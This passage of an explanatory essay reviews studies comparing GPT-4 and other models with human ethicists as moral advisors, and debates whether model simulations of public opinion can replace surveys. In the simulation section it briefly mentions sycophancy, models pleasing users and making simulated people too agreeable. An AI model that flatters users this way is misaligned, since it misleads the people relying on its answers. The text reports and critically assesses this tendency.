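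Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used both versions with 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair, and the researchers chose the other from the best answers by 68 philosophy students. Participants, who didn't know that a machine was involved, rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, though not as more compassionate. They also agreed with GPT-4 more often, by about two pairs out of ten.

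GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Once participants knew that a machine had written one explanation in each pair, they identified it about 71 percent of the time. Many mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's explanations were about a quarter longer, and a published reply argues for the claim in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Most of the acts were also clear-cut, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The test therefore shows more about how well GPT-4 explains a verdict than about whether it reaches the right one in a hard case.

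A study of harder cases found a similar result with older models. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 participants judged answers to 60 scenarios, including dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They correctly identified whether an answer came from a person or a model 64 percent of the time for one GPT-3.5 model and 71 percent for a newer one. In dilemmas where the respondent would have to harm someone personally, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones. On questions without moral content, they preferred the human answers.

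Participants were also less likely to agree with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. This may reflect prejudice against machines, but participants had to guess the source themselves, so some may have attributed an answer to a machine because they disliked it.

Other studies compared models with professional advisers. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) showed 404 people questions from ten advice columns. Participants found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

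Two later studies used *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Danica Dillion and others, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, the comparison involved 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and there was no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed.

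In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed two weaknesses of such comparisons. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have memorized Appiah's answers. They also showed the model one of his replies as an example, which reduced differences in style. The raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public.

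When people rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they compared the two directly without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The figure was 59.6 percent for the public, 55.5 percent for the experts and 51.3 percent for the students. Only the public's result was statistically significant on its own, and just 11 experts made direct comparisons.

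In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew.

| What participants saw | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice reduces people's resistance to machines. But part of the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent may come from a change in the question. Participants who saw only the dilemma said whom they would prefer to ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. Comparing the last two groups avoids this problem and suggests that naming the source lowered the model's share by about seven points.

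These studies measure how good the advice seems to readers. If readers could reliably recognize correct moral advice, high ratings would be evidence that the advice is correct, but this assumption is close to the third premise of the argument from agreement. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advises treating such results with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

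Some faults also can't be seen in a single reply. PsyPost describes research in which models favored inaction more strongly than people do and, unlike people, were biased by whether the answer was yes or no. If a model recommends opposite actions when only the wording of the dilemma changes, at least one recommendation is wrong, but each may sound wise. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that highly rated advice isn't necessarily sound.

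Comparing a model with an ethicist also assumes that some people are moral experts. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that advocates of artificial moral experts make this assumption without examining it in light of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and how anyone could know them. A realist can define a moral expert as someone who is more often right, while an expressivist might mean someone whose attitudes are consistent, well informed and worth sharing.

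An artificial moral advisor can be useful without being an authority. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that these systems should help users examine a dilemma and question their assumptions. On this view, the best measure of an advisor would be whether people reason better after talking to it. High ratings for usefulness don't show that, and a persuasive verdict could discourage people from thinking for themselves.

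### Whether predictions can replace asking people

If models can predict opinion, researchers and governments may be able to skip some surveys. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, because human surveys are expensive, many people don't respond, and representative samples are hard to recruit. Researchers could also use simulations to try out large policy changes or explore situations that haven't happened.

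The largest test that Anthis and colleagues cite covered 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in the experiments' average effects. Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads. For example, a psychologist could test 50 versions of a question on a model, then test the best five on people.

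Anthis and colleagues also describe obstacles to wider use, which they consider solvable. Besides too little variety and errors about particular groups, these include sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, which can make simulated people too agreeable. Models may also reach humanlike answers in ways unlike human thinking, and then fail in situations that researchers haven't tested.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, are more skeptical. They point out that checking a simulation can cost nearly as much as running the survey it would replace, and propose cheaper checks that need little or no human data. One tests logical consistency. If a model's simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and its simulated women at 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. Another tests whether simulated men and women differ where expected,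 as on abortion, and agree on obvious statements such as "A circle is round".

None of the nine models tested passed all the checks. The rating for the average person fell between the ratings for men and women on at least 80 percent of claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. On abortion, three versions of GPT-3.5 put men and women 2.1 to 3.4 points apart, while GPT-4 showed almost no difference.

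The check on group differences is stricter than it needs to be. GPT-4.1 failed it only because men and women differed by 0.12 points on the obvious statements, which would hardly matter in practice. The consistency failures are more serious, because they mean the simulated "average person" often can't represent any mixture of the simulated groups. Fine-tuning on human answers and adding examples to the prompt didn't improve consistency much.

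Neumann and colleagues don't oppose every use of simulation. They mention tasks where it has broad support, such as rating disturbing material that could harm human participants or asking questions that would reveal trade secrets. Even for these tasks, they want evidence that the simulation works.

A rough calculation helps to compare a simulation with a small survey. If a model's estimate of a share $p$ is typically off by $e$, a random sample of about

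$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

people would be equally accurate. For a share near 50 percent, a model that is typically off by 10 points is worth about 25 respondents, and one that is off by 5 points is worth about 100. Simulating more people doesn't reduce the model's error, while interviewing more people does reduce the survey's. A model is therefore most attractive when even 25 suitable respondents are hard to find, but in that case researchers also have little data with which to estimate $e$.

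Replacing surveys with language models would also make future predictions harder to check, because only new answers from people can show that opinion has changed since a model was trained.

Some objections would remain even if predictions were perfect. People who take part in a public consultation can raise a point that the organizers overlooked, change their minds after hearing others, or reject the question. A prediction lets them do none of this and gives them no say in the decision, which matters if a law on euthanasia draws part of its legitimacy from citizens' participation.

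A defender of simulation can answer that ordinary polls don't offer much participation either. A poll of 1,000 people leaves out nearly everyone, and most polls allow only fixed answers. This is a good reply when a poll would only inform a decision, as in market research or questionnaire design, but not when people are entitled to decide for themselves. For example, a hospital that could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient wants help to die would still have to ask her.
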